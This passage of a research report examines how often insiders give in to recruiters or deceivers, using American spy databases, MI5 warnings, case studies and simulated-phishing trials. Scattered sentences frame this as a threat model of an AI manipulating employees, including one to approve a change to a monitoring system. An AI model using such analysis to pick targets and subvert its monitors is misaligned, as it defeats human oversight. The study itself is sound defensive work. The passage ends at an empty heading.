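The American record is consistent with all of these success rates. If foreign services made ten approaches a year and most successes stayed secret, people gave in more often than they refused, but if the services made 10,000 a year, almost everyone refused or ignored them.

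### What official counts of approaches add

Governments rarely publish how many approaches they know about, but MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has said that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states approached at least 10,000 UK nationals on LinkedIn over five years, according to the BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. The targets worked in virtually all government departments and key industries, and MI5 thought its figure was probably too low, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*.

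MI5 later raised the number to more than 20,000, according to TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets*. The two counts may overlap, but the first concerned hostile states in general, while City AM's *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs* attributes the 20,000 approaches to suspected Chinese operatives.

Dividing the American rate of 0.6 known recruits a year by the first British figure, which comes to 2,000 approaches a year, gives a success rate of about 0.03%. The rate would be 0.3% if one success in ten became known, and 3% if one in a hundred did, so the result depends heavily on how many cases go undetected. It should not be treated as an estimate, because the figures come from different countries and periods, and the American recruits include people whom foreign services met in person, while the British approaches took place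 only online.

A count of people recruited in Britain would also need a definition of success. MI5 warned that people who accepted a fake profile's request might then have been lured into sharing secrets, but the published totals do not distinguish between people who ignored the request, accepted it, chatted or revealed something. Accepting is probably common. DIGIT, a technology news site, cites University of Portsmouth research suggesting that 16.8 million UK LinkedIn users may have accepted contacts they did not know. Most of those contacts presumably had nothing to do with espionage, and accepting a request is a much smaller step than sharing a secret.

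In November 2025, MI5 told British lawmakers that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles for "outreach at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security (Hui, Associated Press, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). In June 2026, the FBI, MI5 and their Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts jointly warned about recruitment through job sites (South China Morning Post, *US and 'Five Eyes' allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat*, 2026).

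*Spionaj chinez pe LinkedIn*, by the Romanian magazine Capital, describes the recruitment method from the joint warning. Officers of China's military intelligence services, or people working with them, pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. They advertise jobs for foreign policy or defence analysts and read the applicants' CVs. They then interview promising candidates by video and ask about their government contacts or military work. A successful candidate writes a trial report, perhaps on China's foreign relations or on trade. The recruiters then ask for more sensitive material over encrypted messaging and pay for each report.

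This is a false flag, an approach in which the recruiter hides whom they work for so that the target misjudges whom they are helping. Herbig describes an earlier case, in which an American in China answered an advertisement for writers of political papers in 2004. He eventually took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence, which wanted him to get a government job with access to secrets, but he never got one.

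The sequence screens applicants much as cryptocurrency investment scams screen victims, but recruiters have to be more selective than scammers. The joint warning lists clearance holders and military staff as targets, along with people who have indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think-tank employees.

The success rate of this kind of recruitment depends heavily on the stages at which counting starts and stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people see an advertisement, 200 apply, 20 write a trial report and two hand over something secret. Those two are 0.02% of the people who saw the advertisement, 1% of applicants and 10% of those who wrote a report. Someone could quote any of the three figures as the share of people who gave in. People who write reports also differ from those who never applied, so the 10% would not hold for an average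 official.

The authorities have reasons to warn widely, and outsiders cannot check how MI5 decides that a profile belongs to a spy. A single message from a spy might look much like one from an ordinary fraudster or an overeager recruitment agency. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in London called the June 2026 allegations "completely false", according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*.

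Prosecutions since 2015 could update the number of known spies, but like Herbig's data, they leave out people who refused an approach, because prosecutors have no reason to charge them. Many cases against suspected spies also end without a verdict. City AM reports that British prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China because they could not get the government to confirm that China was a threat to national security, so the case never established whether the men had spied.

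In the United States, annual counts of prosecutions have been a poor guide to how many officials were leaking. Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Department of Justice, which opened 26 cases, identified 14 suspects and obtained no indictments. Under President Obama, the department prosecuted roughly a dozen people, more than in all the earlier decades since 1945. This increase partly reflected a change of policy and better use of electronic records.

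These sources tell us very little about the yield. It could be near zero, or it could be several per cent for online approaches. For patient recruitment in person, the public record does not rule out even a majority. To narrow this range, a security service would have to find out how each approach in a defined set ended. If it followed 300 comparable approaches and none succeeded, it could be about 95% confident that the yield was below 1%. It could not conclude this even from 20,000 approaches if their outcomes were unknown.

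### Do insiders resist, or do few face a skilful approach?

The low number of known recruits could mean that insiders are hard to recruit. From 1947 to 1989, the Soviet Union was the main customer for American secrets and had good reason to want more. Yet the database contains only 41 people from those 43 years recruited by any foreign service. Even ten times as many would be fewer than ten a year. If well-placed Americans had been easy to recruit, Soviet officers would presumably have recruited more of them.

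Background checks may help explain this, because they let the government turn away some of the people most likely to sell secrets. People with clearances also sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn, so it is hard to persuade them that handing over a classified file is routine. Both the checks and the agreements make it harder to apply the low rate to a software maintainer or an AI engineer whose employer does much less checking.

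But the record would look much the same if services rarely made a serious attempt. A failed attempt can harm the service. Under the condition given earlier for approaching a single insider, a service that would lose as much from a failure as it would gain from a success should approach only people who are more likely than not to comply. It might then make three approaches a year and succeed with two. The record would show very few recruits even though most of the people approached had complied, and it would contain no evidence about the people the service had judged too risky to approach.

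The large British totals do not show how well people resist a capable recruiter, because many of the messages may have been crude. A parliamentary researcher contacted by one of the two profiles that MI5 identified in November 2025 said that the message, which offered him a job, was in poor English, according to Antena 3. The MP he worked for thought that somebody early in their career might still have believed it. Anyone who deleted the message showed that they could spot a dubious job offer, which is much easier than resisting months of attention from a capable recruiter who has studied them.

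Friends and relatives brought in 11 of the 27 spies recruited since 1990, compared with seven of 33 in the first period. They often have a target's trust before they ask for anything, but most of them presumably had far less training in recruitment than an intelligence officer. Their success makes it less plausible that people with access refuse whoever asks, although nobody knows how many other friends and relatives asked and were refused.

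On balance, there is better evidence that people resist low-effort approaches than that they resist skilled ones. Thousands of people in one country have received a suspicious message and, as far as anyone has shown, few of them went on to betray secrets. There is no comparable group for skilled recruitment attempts, because the people who turned them down are mostly absent from the public record.

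## What set apart the insiders who gave in?

Spies who were caught have left trial papers, press coverage and sometimes long interviews. Some of them had experienced debt, loss or loneliness, but so had many colleagues who never betrayed anything. If these troubles did lead them to spy, research on fraud victims might help predict which insiders an AI could manipulate.

### Why they spied

Researchers recorded every motive they could find for each of the 209 Americans in the espionage database and chose a main one for anyone who had several. The table, from Herbig's figures, counts each person once, by only or main motive.

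| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of those who began spying since 1990, 37% did so mainly for money and just over 35% from divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause before the United States. The main motive was disgruntlement, usually resentment over treatment at work, for 15%, and ingratiation, the wish to win somebody's favour, for another 10%. Nobody spied mainly because of coercion. Herbig explains that recruiters lost their two most common threats, which were to harm relatives living under Communist rule in Eastern Europe and to expose someone as homosexual.

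Few of the recent spies earned much. Researchers could establish what 50 of those who began spying in 1990 or later were paid, and 34 of them received nothing. Across all three periods, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted from conviction and did not ask for money.

A desire for money can also hide another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, first wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. In later interviews, he said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Charney and Irvin (2016) warn in *The Psychology of Espionage* that broad labels can lead to explanations as simple as "Ames was greedy". The labels also depend on published accounts, and Herbig notes that spies tend to describe their past intentions generously once caught.

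Two-thirds of the people who began spying since 1990 had more than one motive. Money was a main or minor motive for 37 of the 67, divided loyalties for 30, ingratiation for 22, disgruntlement for 20 and recognition for 18. Recognition, which means wanting a better job or wanting an important person to treat one as an expert, was almost never the main reason for spying.

These totals combine volunteers and recruits. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* separates them, using a government database of 148 American spies from 1945 to 1998. The columns add up to more than 100% because one spy could have several motives.

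| Motive | Volunteers | Recruits of a friend or relative | Recruits of a foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 73% | 56% | 53% |
| Ideology | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| Disgruntlement or revenge | 36% | 4% | 17% |
| Ingratiation | 17% | 60% | 3% |
| Coercion | 0% | 4% | 20% |

Grievances mainly motivated people who volunteered. Friends and relatives who recruited someone could rely on that person's wish to please them. Michael Walker, a young sailor whose father ran a spy ring in the US Navy, testified that he spied for the money and to please his father.

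The last column covers only 30 people, so one person changes a figure by about three percentage points. The figures also depend on how researchers classify a foreign agent who first befriends the target. Only one of the 30 supposedly wanted to please anybody, but later cases suggest that friendship can be an important part of foreign recruitment.

### Debts, divorces and affairs

Herbig also reports the personal troubles people had in the six months before they began spying. Of all 209, 33% reportedly had trouble with debt, 10% had marital problems, 10% had begun an extramarital affair, 9% had separated or divorced, and 3% had lost a relative or close friend.

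She warns that much of this information is missing. Someone whose debts no journalist discovered counts as having none, so the true share in debt was probably higher than a third. But journalists also look for troubles that might explain a betrayal, and may make an ordinary debt sound desperate.

The psychologist Terry Thompson, who interviewed convicted spies, describes two stages. First, a problem builds over months while the person thinks about espionage but resists it. Then a smaller event prompts them to act. In Herbig's example, someone going through an expensive divorce receives one more lawyer's bill, and spying suddenly looks like a solution.

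The database gives this account limited support. It lists an immediate financial crisis as the trigger in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation in five and a threat in two. That is at most 39 people, less than a fifth of the total. Other triggers may have gone unrecorded, but a researcher who knows the month in which someone began spying can usually find something unpleasant that happened shortly before.

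The account also fits volunteers better than recruits. A volunteer chooses when to contact an embassy, so the events of that week may help explain the decision. A recruit's timing depends partly on when the recruiter appears, and an attractive offer could start the process without any crisis.

### What imprisoned spies told interviewers

After the Walker spy ring was exposed in 1985, American agencies began interviewing imprisoned spies in a programme called Project Slammer. Fischer's *Espionage* describes the first 30 subjects, who took psychological tests and talked for hours with psychologists and counterintelligence specialists. The interviewers also spoke to people who had known the subjects.

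Two nearly opposite personality types recurred among the spies. Some were passive, easily influenced and low in self-esteem, much like the popular idea of a scam victim. Far more were dominant, manipulative and self-serving, which makes them sound more like scammers.

None of the 30 had taken a trusted job in order to spy. The researchers concluded that people who were already psychologically vulnerable had later faced a crisis and turned to espionage as a way out. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the Army, had a history of psychiatric treatment. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. He did most of his spying during the three years before his wife died.

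According to the project's 1990 interim report, as summarised by Charney and Irvin, the spies believed they were special and exempt from security rules. They also convinced themselves that espionage was their only option and hurt nobody. This self-deception is a little like that of a fraud victim who explains away each warning, but the spies were excusing harm to other people.

The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three spies while working with their defence teams. The best known is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Charney concluded that people decide to spy because of "an intolerable sense of personal failure", as each person privately defines it. He divides a spy's life into ten stages, beginning with experiences that make the person sensitive to failure, followed by mounting stress and a crisis. In his account, spying at first restores the person's self-worth, but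 later they regret it and feel trapped, lonely and dependent on their handler, the intelligence officer who manages them.

This theory is hard to test because each person defines failure privately. An employee with a good salary and a recent promotion could still feel like a failure, and an interviewer who already knows that the person spied will probably find some disappointment. Charney's account may describe these three men well, but it would not help a recruiter or an employer identify the next spy.

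Ursula Wilder, a CIA psychologist, attributes espionage to a combination of personality, opportunity and crisis. Opportunity helps explain why a reckless person in debt might steal secrets in one job but just borrow more money in another.

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe a "critical path" that starts with a predisposition, followed by a stressful event, worrying behaviour and a poor response by the organisation. According to Herbig, Shaw's earlier work counts marriages, births and promotions as possible stresses, along with deaths and demotions. By that definition, nearly everyone has been under stress at some point.

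The last step in the path differs most from the others because it concerns what the employer does. A 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study, described by Herbig, compared spies with insiders who sabotaged computer systems and found that organisations had often missed or ignored earlier rule violations. William Kampiles, who stole a CIA manual, told interviewers that a private talk about what was going wrong in his life might have stopped him. He had reason to shift some of the blame, but his account at least suggests that an employer's response can matter.

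These accounts agree on much, but they all draw on the same small population of Americans who got caught, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Colleagues who had the same troubles

Debt and divorce are common, so to show that they make people more likely to spy, researchers would have to compare their rates among spies and loyal colleagues. Most of these studies have no such comparison group.

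The rough rate calculated earlier implies that, of a million people who hold clearances for 30 years, about ten would become known spies. If a third of spies are in debt, that is about three of the ten. If 10% of the million were in similar debt at a comparable time, about one in 33,000 of them would become a known spy, compared with one in 129,000 of the others. Debt would then roughly quadruple the risk, but 99,997 of the 100,000 people in debt would never become known spies. If a third of the million were in debt, those people would be no more likely than the others to become known spies.

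Fischer accepts that only a "tiny fraction" of people under severe stress would even consider espionage. Charney and Irvin report a related argument from Carson Eoyang, who studied models of espionage: screening people by their traits would exclude many who would never have spied and still admit some who would. He thought spies and heroic patriots might have similar personalities.

The interviews also cover only spies who were in prison and willing to talk. If troubled spies are easier to catch, the interviews would make spies in general seem more troubled than they are.

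Spies can be loosely compared with loyal staff on whether they had foreign relatives. Fischer reports that 39% of the spies in the 1998 database did, which she says was well above the share among people with clearances, though she gives no figure for that group. The share was 70% among spies whom foreign services recruited and 33% among volunteers.

Even this difference may result more from recruiters' choices than from anything about the recruits, because an intelligence service might approach people with family abroad more often, expecting them to be sympathetic or easier to meet. In most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from or lived in friendly countries.

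A better study would compare each recruit with colleagues of similar age, rank and access who had the same debts or marital problems but refused a similar approach. Until someone does this, personal crises can help explain why a particular person acted when they did, but they give little reason to assume that an unhappy employee is easy to recruit.

### Three cases

Benjamin Bishop, Gregg Bergersen and James Fondren all had access to American defence secrets, and each gave some to a person he trusted. Court records and reporting indicate what persuaded each man, but their cases cannot show how often such approaches work.

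#### Bishop

Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, worked as a contractor at the headquarters of US Pacific Command in Hawaii. In June 2011 he began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student in the United States and hid it (Zimmerman, 2014). She was 27, and he was 60 when he was sentenced. According to the Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 87 Months*, he emailed her secret information about joint planning between the United States and South Korea in March 2012. He also kept classified documents at home, including a photograph of a Chinese naval asset that he had retrieved at her request.

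He said in court that he had been trying to help with her doctoral thesis and "went too far", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Ex-defense contractor gets prison for telling U.S. secrets*. While awaiting trial, he contacted her from a halfway house although the court had forbidden it. The judge told him that his girlfriend "has control over you", Fox News' *Defense contractor in Hawaii gets 7 years for giving military secrets* reports.

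Bishop's case resembles a romance scam more than the other two do. He wanted to help someone he loved, and he stayed attached to her even after he faced prison. Booth similarly kept paying after meeting another woman the same man had deceived. But Bishop knew his girlfriend in real life, and the offences he admitted would have been crimes even if she was not a spy. His case shows that a romantic attachment can lead an experienced officer to break rules he knows well. It is weaker evidence that an intelligence service could create such an attachment on purpose.

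#### Bergersen

Bergersen analysed weapons policy for the Defense Department agency that oversees arms sales to other countries. In 2006 a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo met him at a party. Kuo was secretly working for a Chinese official, but he told Bergersen that the information would go to Taiwan, an American partner. Bergersen appears to have believed this false-flag story.

He was 51 and hoped for a well-paid job with a defence company after leaving the government. According to the Taipei Times (2008), Kuo offered to make him a partner in a consulting firm at $300,000 to $400,000 a year. Meanwhile, Kuo gave him small gifts, took him to Las Vegas, and paid for shows and gambling there.

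Bergersen knew he was committing a crime, despite the false flag. The FBI recorded him saying he would go to jail if anyone found out he was Kuo's source. The Department of Justice's *Former Defense Department Official Sentenced to 57 Months in Prison* (2008) describes a document from which he had cut the title and every classification marking. He pointed out the cuts to Kuo as proof that the contents were secret.

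In court, Bergersen said he had believed he was helping Taiwan develop an air defence system and had not acted for money. Prosecutors disputed this, according to *Defendant Sentenced in Espionage Case* (2008). Both explanations may be partly true. The false flag could have made the betrayal seem less serious to him, while the promised job gave him a reason to take the risk.

Kuo's handlers gave him about $50,000, and the Taipei Times reports that he spent most of it getting close to Bergersen. They also assigned an intelligence officer to live in New Orleans and act as Kuo's courier. Few scammers could justify this much effort for one person, but it made sense for Kuo's handlers because Bergersen could supply American plans for arms sales to Taiwan.

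#### Fondren

Kuo's other source was Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who started a consulting business in 1998. Kuo was his only client. In March 1999, on a trip to China, Kuo introduced him to the Chinese official, and the two men exchanged more than 40 emails over the next 20 months. In 2001 Fondren took a civilian job at the Pentagon and regained a Top Secret clearance. He kept writing "opinion papers" for Kuo, which began to include material from his new job.

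The Department of Justice alleged in *Defense Department Official Charged with Espionage Conspiracy* (2009) that Fondren sold the papers for $350 to $800 each and that eight of them contained classified information. According to the department, the Chinese official told Kuo to make Fondren think the customer was Taiwan's military. Herbig gives higher prices, from $800 to $1,500, and doubts that Fondren believed the story about Taiwan, since he knew the Chinese official himself. Even at her highest price, those eight papers would have earned him only $12,000.

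The Department of Justice reports that the jury convicted Fondren over a single paper, which contained information at the lowest level of classification, and for two false statements to the FBI. The jury acquitted him of the other charges, including conspiracy.

Fondren's case shows how a paid arrangement can change without a new recruitment attempt. When he wrote his first papers, he had no government job and was selling his general knowledge of Asia. Once he had access again, he could make a paper more useful by adding a little of what he saw at work. He never had to decide to become a spy, and stopping would have meant losing his only client and disappointing a friend. The false job advertisements described in the recent joint FBI and MI5 warning lead applicants through a similar series of small steps.

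#### What the cases have in common

Neither Bergersen nor Fondren fits the account of a long crisis and sudden trigger very well. At his trial, Bergersen blamed addictions to alcohol and gambling, but the offer of a good job after retirement seems to have tempted him most. Fondren wanted his consulting business to succeed. Many of their colleagues must have had similar ambitions, so Kuo did not have to search for somebody in despair.

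Friendship also made the approaches harder to refuse. Herbig describes work by Randy Burkett that applies the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence to recruiting spies. When a recruiter does the target a small favour, the target feels obliged to return it, and the exchange can grow to include requests for sensitive information. Kuo's dinners, trips and payments fit this pattern, although a person who returns one favour won't necessarily agree to commit a crime.

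Insiders may also cooperate when they know who is asking. In 2017 Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, met a man in Shanghai and "quickly concluded" that he worked for Chinese intelligence, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage*. A jury later convicted Mallory of offences connected with passing classified documents to a Chinese agent. Training staff to recognise recruiters would not have been enough to stop him.

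### Lonely people in the right offices

Bishop, Bergersen and Fondren were experienced professionals, but junior staff may see the same documents. During the Cold War, the East German security service, the Stasi, sent agents to court lonely women working as secretaries in West German organisations. Charney and Irvin distinguish these "Romeo" operations from honey traps, in which an intelligence service arranges a seduction and then threatens to expose the target. The secretaries often spied because they had come to care for the agent.

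These Stasi operations closely resemble romance scams. An agent found somebody who wanted companionship, presented himself as a suitable partner and used the relationship to make requests. Unlike romance scammers, though, the Stasi needed lonely people who worked in particular offices.

The Stasi could find such people because a large ministry employs many secretaries, who see valuable documents without being especially senior. An intelligence service that wanted a document might therefore have dozens of possible targets, a few of whom would probably be lonely. It would not have that choice if it needed a particular minister to sign an order. Similarly, an AI trying to obtain an internal report could choose among the many employees able to copy it, but it would have only two or three possible targets if it needed someone to approve a change to a monitoring system.

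The operations show that a determined intelligence service can find someone who is both lonely and has access, but because it is unknown how often the agents failed, we can't conclude that lonely secretaries usually gave in.

### What fraud victims and recruited insiders share

Attachment to another person can make both fraud victims and insiders do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Herbig finds that spies often describe their actions as helping a husband, a lover, a friend or a handler. One CIA study she quotes describes the relationship with the handler as often personal and intense, at least for the spy. Hanssen, who had fooled his FBI colleagues for years, wrote to his Russian handlers in 2000 that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and got only silence in return, much as a scam victim might write to a supposed fiancé who has stopped replying.

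Money worries are another common weakness, though heavy debts may make someone a poor target for an investment scam but a good one for a recruiter who offers to pay. Thompson also describes spies who urgently needed money and could not delay gratification, which resembles the impulsiveness Whitty found in romance-scam victims.

Hope for a better future can be as useful to a recruiter as distress. Bergersen's partnership and the profits on a fake investment account were both rewards that seemed close but never came. The desire for recognition is more specific to professionals, because a recruiter can appeal to it by praising their expertise and asking for more of it. Requests for advice are normal in many jobs, so this approach is hard to notice.

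Coercion is common in fraud, as the large number of extortion complaints shows, but no known American spy who began after 1979 acted mainly because of it. Charney and Irvin consider it the least reliable way to recruit, because a coerced person does as little as possible and looks for a way out. A recruiter who wants years of documents would have good reason to avoid it. Coercion might still be enough for a single act, such as approving one change, and an insider who gave in to blackmail would have strong reasons to hide it.

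Some insiders acted out of ideology, a motive that has much less of a parallel among fraud victims. Ana Montes, the defence analyst recruited for Cuba as a student, said at her sentencing that she "felt morally obligated" to help the island defend itself. Walter and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. A fake charity can also exploit a donor's beliefs, but the donor thinks the money will do good and breaks no duty by giving it, whereas Montes knew she was betraying her employer and thought it was right.

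Fraud victims also rarely have a grievance against an employer, because most are spending their own money and have nobody to punish. An insider may feel that the organisation deserves harm, or at least no longer deserves loyalty. Charney observed that spies who were angry with their own agency often still saw themselves as patriots. Grievances were much more common among spies who volunteered than among those recruited by foreign services, but this may partly be because the angriest people volunteered before anyone approached them.

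Most of the known spies also understood they were breaking a rule, whereas fraud victims usually think they are investing, helping or protecting themselves. In this respect a spy like Bergersen is closer to an embezzler than to a fraud victim, and Fischer suggests comparing espionage with embezzlement and police corruption. Fraud is the better comparison for an insider who is tricked into a harmful act that looks routine. If an AI had to persuade an engineer to knowingly break a rule, the engineer's opinion of the company and its purpose could matter more than loneliness or debt.

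## Do professionals resist deception better than other people?

Most known spies understood that they were breaking a rule, but an insider can also do harm by agreeing to a request that looks routine. Many employers test their staff for this with simulated phishing, in which they send harmless imitations of the deceptive messages that real phishers send in bulk. The employer knows who received each message and who responded, so these trials measure yield directly, whereas espionage records include only the people who were caught.

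### Two large workplace trials

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses phishing tests that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, ran on 19,789 employees between January and October 2023. The employees included doctors, nurses, office workers and IT staff. They received one test email in each of eight months and failed if they clicked on its link.

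The failure rate depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the holiday policy. Even similar subjects could produce very different results, since just 7.6% clicked on a message about signing up for staff benefits, far fewer than for the holiday policy.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails. On average, about 13% of recipients clicked on each email. If everyone had been equally likely to click, roughly two-thirds of employees would have done so at least once. The actual 56% was somewhat lower, so some people were more susceptible than others, but the susceptible group was not a small minority.

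Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Of these employees, 32.1% clicked on at least one link or attachment, and 25.4% took what the researchers called a dangerous action, such as entering a password on a fake website or enabling a program hidden in a document.

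These rates are much lower than the hospital's partly because two-thirds of the company's participants saw a warning above each simulated email. People who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, close to the hospital's average. A short, general warning that the message looked suspicious reduced this to less than 4%, and a detailed list of reasons worked no better.

People who used computers all day for one specialised task, such as shop staff at a sales terminal, were the most likely to fail. Office workers who used computers for many purposes did no better than people who rarely used them. The youngest employees, aged 18 and 19, clicked most often, while people aged 60 and over were among the best performers. This is further evidence against treating old age as a general sign of gullibility, although people of that age who still work may differ from those who have retired.

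Some people fall for phishing repeatedly. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with about 9% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees, such as technical skill or job pressures. An attacker who had these results could therefore pick better targets. But most staff had not clicked on the previous email, so they still accounted for many of the later clicks.

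### How much training helps

The hospital also tested training. When employees clicked a link in a simulated phishing email, four randomly chosen groups saw a lesson about phishing and a fifth saw only an error page. Over the following months, the trained groups' failure rate averaged just 1.7 percentage points below the untrained group's. The failure rate could differ by almost 30 points depending on which email employees received.

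More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course had no detectable benefit either. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

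At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, training appeared to make people worse at resisting deception. Half of the participants were directed to a voluntary training page after a dangerous action. This half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The researchers suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

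Other results are more encouraging. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covered more than 2.9 million simulated phishing emails at six institutions and found a median click rate of 16.7%. Employees became less likely to click as campaigns were repeated, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether employees learned or the emails changed. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to the company trial, found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for failing another test worked just as well. If so, much of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

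An organisation should therefore not assume that its engineers or officials are hard to deceive because they have completed a course.

### Technical staff and managers

The available trials do not show that IT staff resist deception better than their colleagues. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on 9,129 university employees, in which an AI system wrote about half of the emails. Connor (2022), writing for the security company F-Secure, describes a test on 82,402 people in four organisations. Two of these had IT or DevOps departments (DevOps staff build and run software systems), and IT-Online reports their results.

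| Organisation | Group | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | IT and information security | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| University | Administration and leadership | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| University | Anyone who supervises staff | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| University | All employees | 11.5% | 5.1% |
| F-Secure, first organisation | DevOps | 26% | – |
| F-Secure, first organisation | IT | 24% | – |
| F-Secure, first organisation | All employees | 25% | – |
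| F-Secure, second organisation | DevOps | 30% | – |
| F-Secure, second organisation | IT | 21% | – |
| F-Secure, second organisation | All employees | 11% | – |

The university had only 201 IT and security staff, of whom 27 (13%) clicked and ten (5%) entered data, so chance could easily hide a moderate difference in either direction. The overall average also includes many student workers, who clicked more often than most. Among the remaining employees, 10% clicked and about 4% entered data, so the IT staff look slightly worse than their colleagues.

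F-Secure sells protection against such attacks and benefits from alarming results, but other research suggests the same. Pavlica (2025) tested 430 people for a university thesis and found no significant difference between job roles, although the sample was probably too small to detect anything but a large difference. The technical staff in F-Secure's study were also more aware of earlier phishing attempts than their colleagues. They were often worse at reporting threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IT and DevOps Staff More Likely to Click on Phishing Links*.

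A job title is a crude measure of expertise. An IT department may include both people who repair printers and people who study malicious software, and none of these trials separates the two groups. Some technical staff may also click a suspicious link out of curiosity, thinking they can examine it safely. The results are good evidence that working with computers does not by itself protect people from phishing, but weaker evidence about specialists in deception.

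The university trial also shows that a single susceptibility figure for managers can be misleading. People who supervised others were less likely than average to enter data in response to an email that appeared to come from their own supervisor (6.6% compared with 10.9%), but more likely to do so in response to one about a coming solar eclipse (6.0% compared with 3.3%).

The choice of email mattered much more than the recipient's role. Only about 1% of recipients entered data in response to an unexpected job offer from an unfamiliar colleague, a tenth of the rate for the supervisor's email. The supervisor's email comes closer to spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one person, because it used a real working relationship, though a well-prepared attacker would know much more about the target.

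### What a click shows

The share of people who click overstates how many would give an attacker what they want, by an amount that varies between workplaces. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of emails but, where the employer measured it, entered their credentials only 3.0% of the time. At the company Lain studied, nearly three-quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action.

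Even entering a password doesn't show that someone would knowingly take a serious risk. A nurse who opens a holiday policy thinks her employer sent it, and she might refuse at once if a stranger offered her money for patient records. Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst who cut the classification markings from a document, knowingly broke a rule. None of these trials asked employees to do that, and it is hard to see how an employer could test it realistically without harming its staff.

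However, an attacker can sometimes use an employee who doesn't know they are helping. Suppose three employees can approve a change, and each has an 11% chance of entering a password after an email that appears to come from their supervisor. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one enters a password is about 30%. With the university's job-offer email, it would be about 3%. The attacker might still be unable to approve the change with a stolen password, because the system may require a second check or another person's agreement.

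The trials could also understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Lain and colleagues tested broad campaigns, not individually written messages, and the employees knew that their company sometimes sent simulations. The company cancelled another planned test, in which the sender posed as the chief executive, because it caused so much confusion. Of their tests, that one would probably have most resembled an attack on people with authority.

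### Staff who can move money

Criminals run that kind of attack for profit. In business email compromise, they impersonate an executive, colleague or supplier, or take over that person's account, and ask an employee to make a payment. Reported losses in the United States were almost $3.05 billion in 2025, mostly through wire transfers, according to CyberScoop. These losses were second only to those from investment fraud and more than three times those from romance fraud, according to a ranking by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre.

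These losses show that strangers regularly get people with authority to misuse it, and can do so without first persuading them to be disloyal. The losses don't show that finance staff are unusually gullible. Finance staff handle large sums and pay invoices every day, so a criminal who deceives one of them once may receive more than a private victim could ever pay.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* describes a real attack on the same university. The attackers took over seven accounts, targeted senior people with urgent messages and tried to divert payments overseas. They also created rules in the victims' inboxes to hide what they were doing. University staff spent more than 2,000 hours dealing with the attack.

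In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent criminals HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers. According to Hong Kong police, the employee had received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals had used AI to create these likenesses from existing recordings.

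The employee was right to be suspicious, and checking with colleagues was sensible. The mistake was to check through a meeting that the attackers had arranged. A call to the financial officer's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud, even if the employee could not tell a false video from a real one. It is therefore hard to learn much from the case about the employee's general susceptibility. We can learn more about the payment process, in which a convincing meeting could be enough to release $25 million.

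### Officials' accounts and cloned voices

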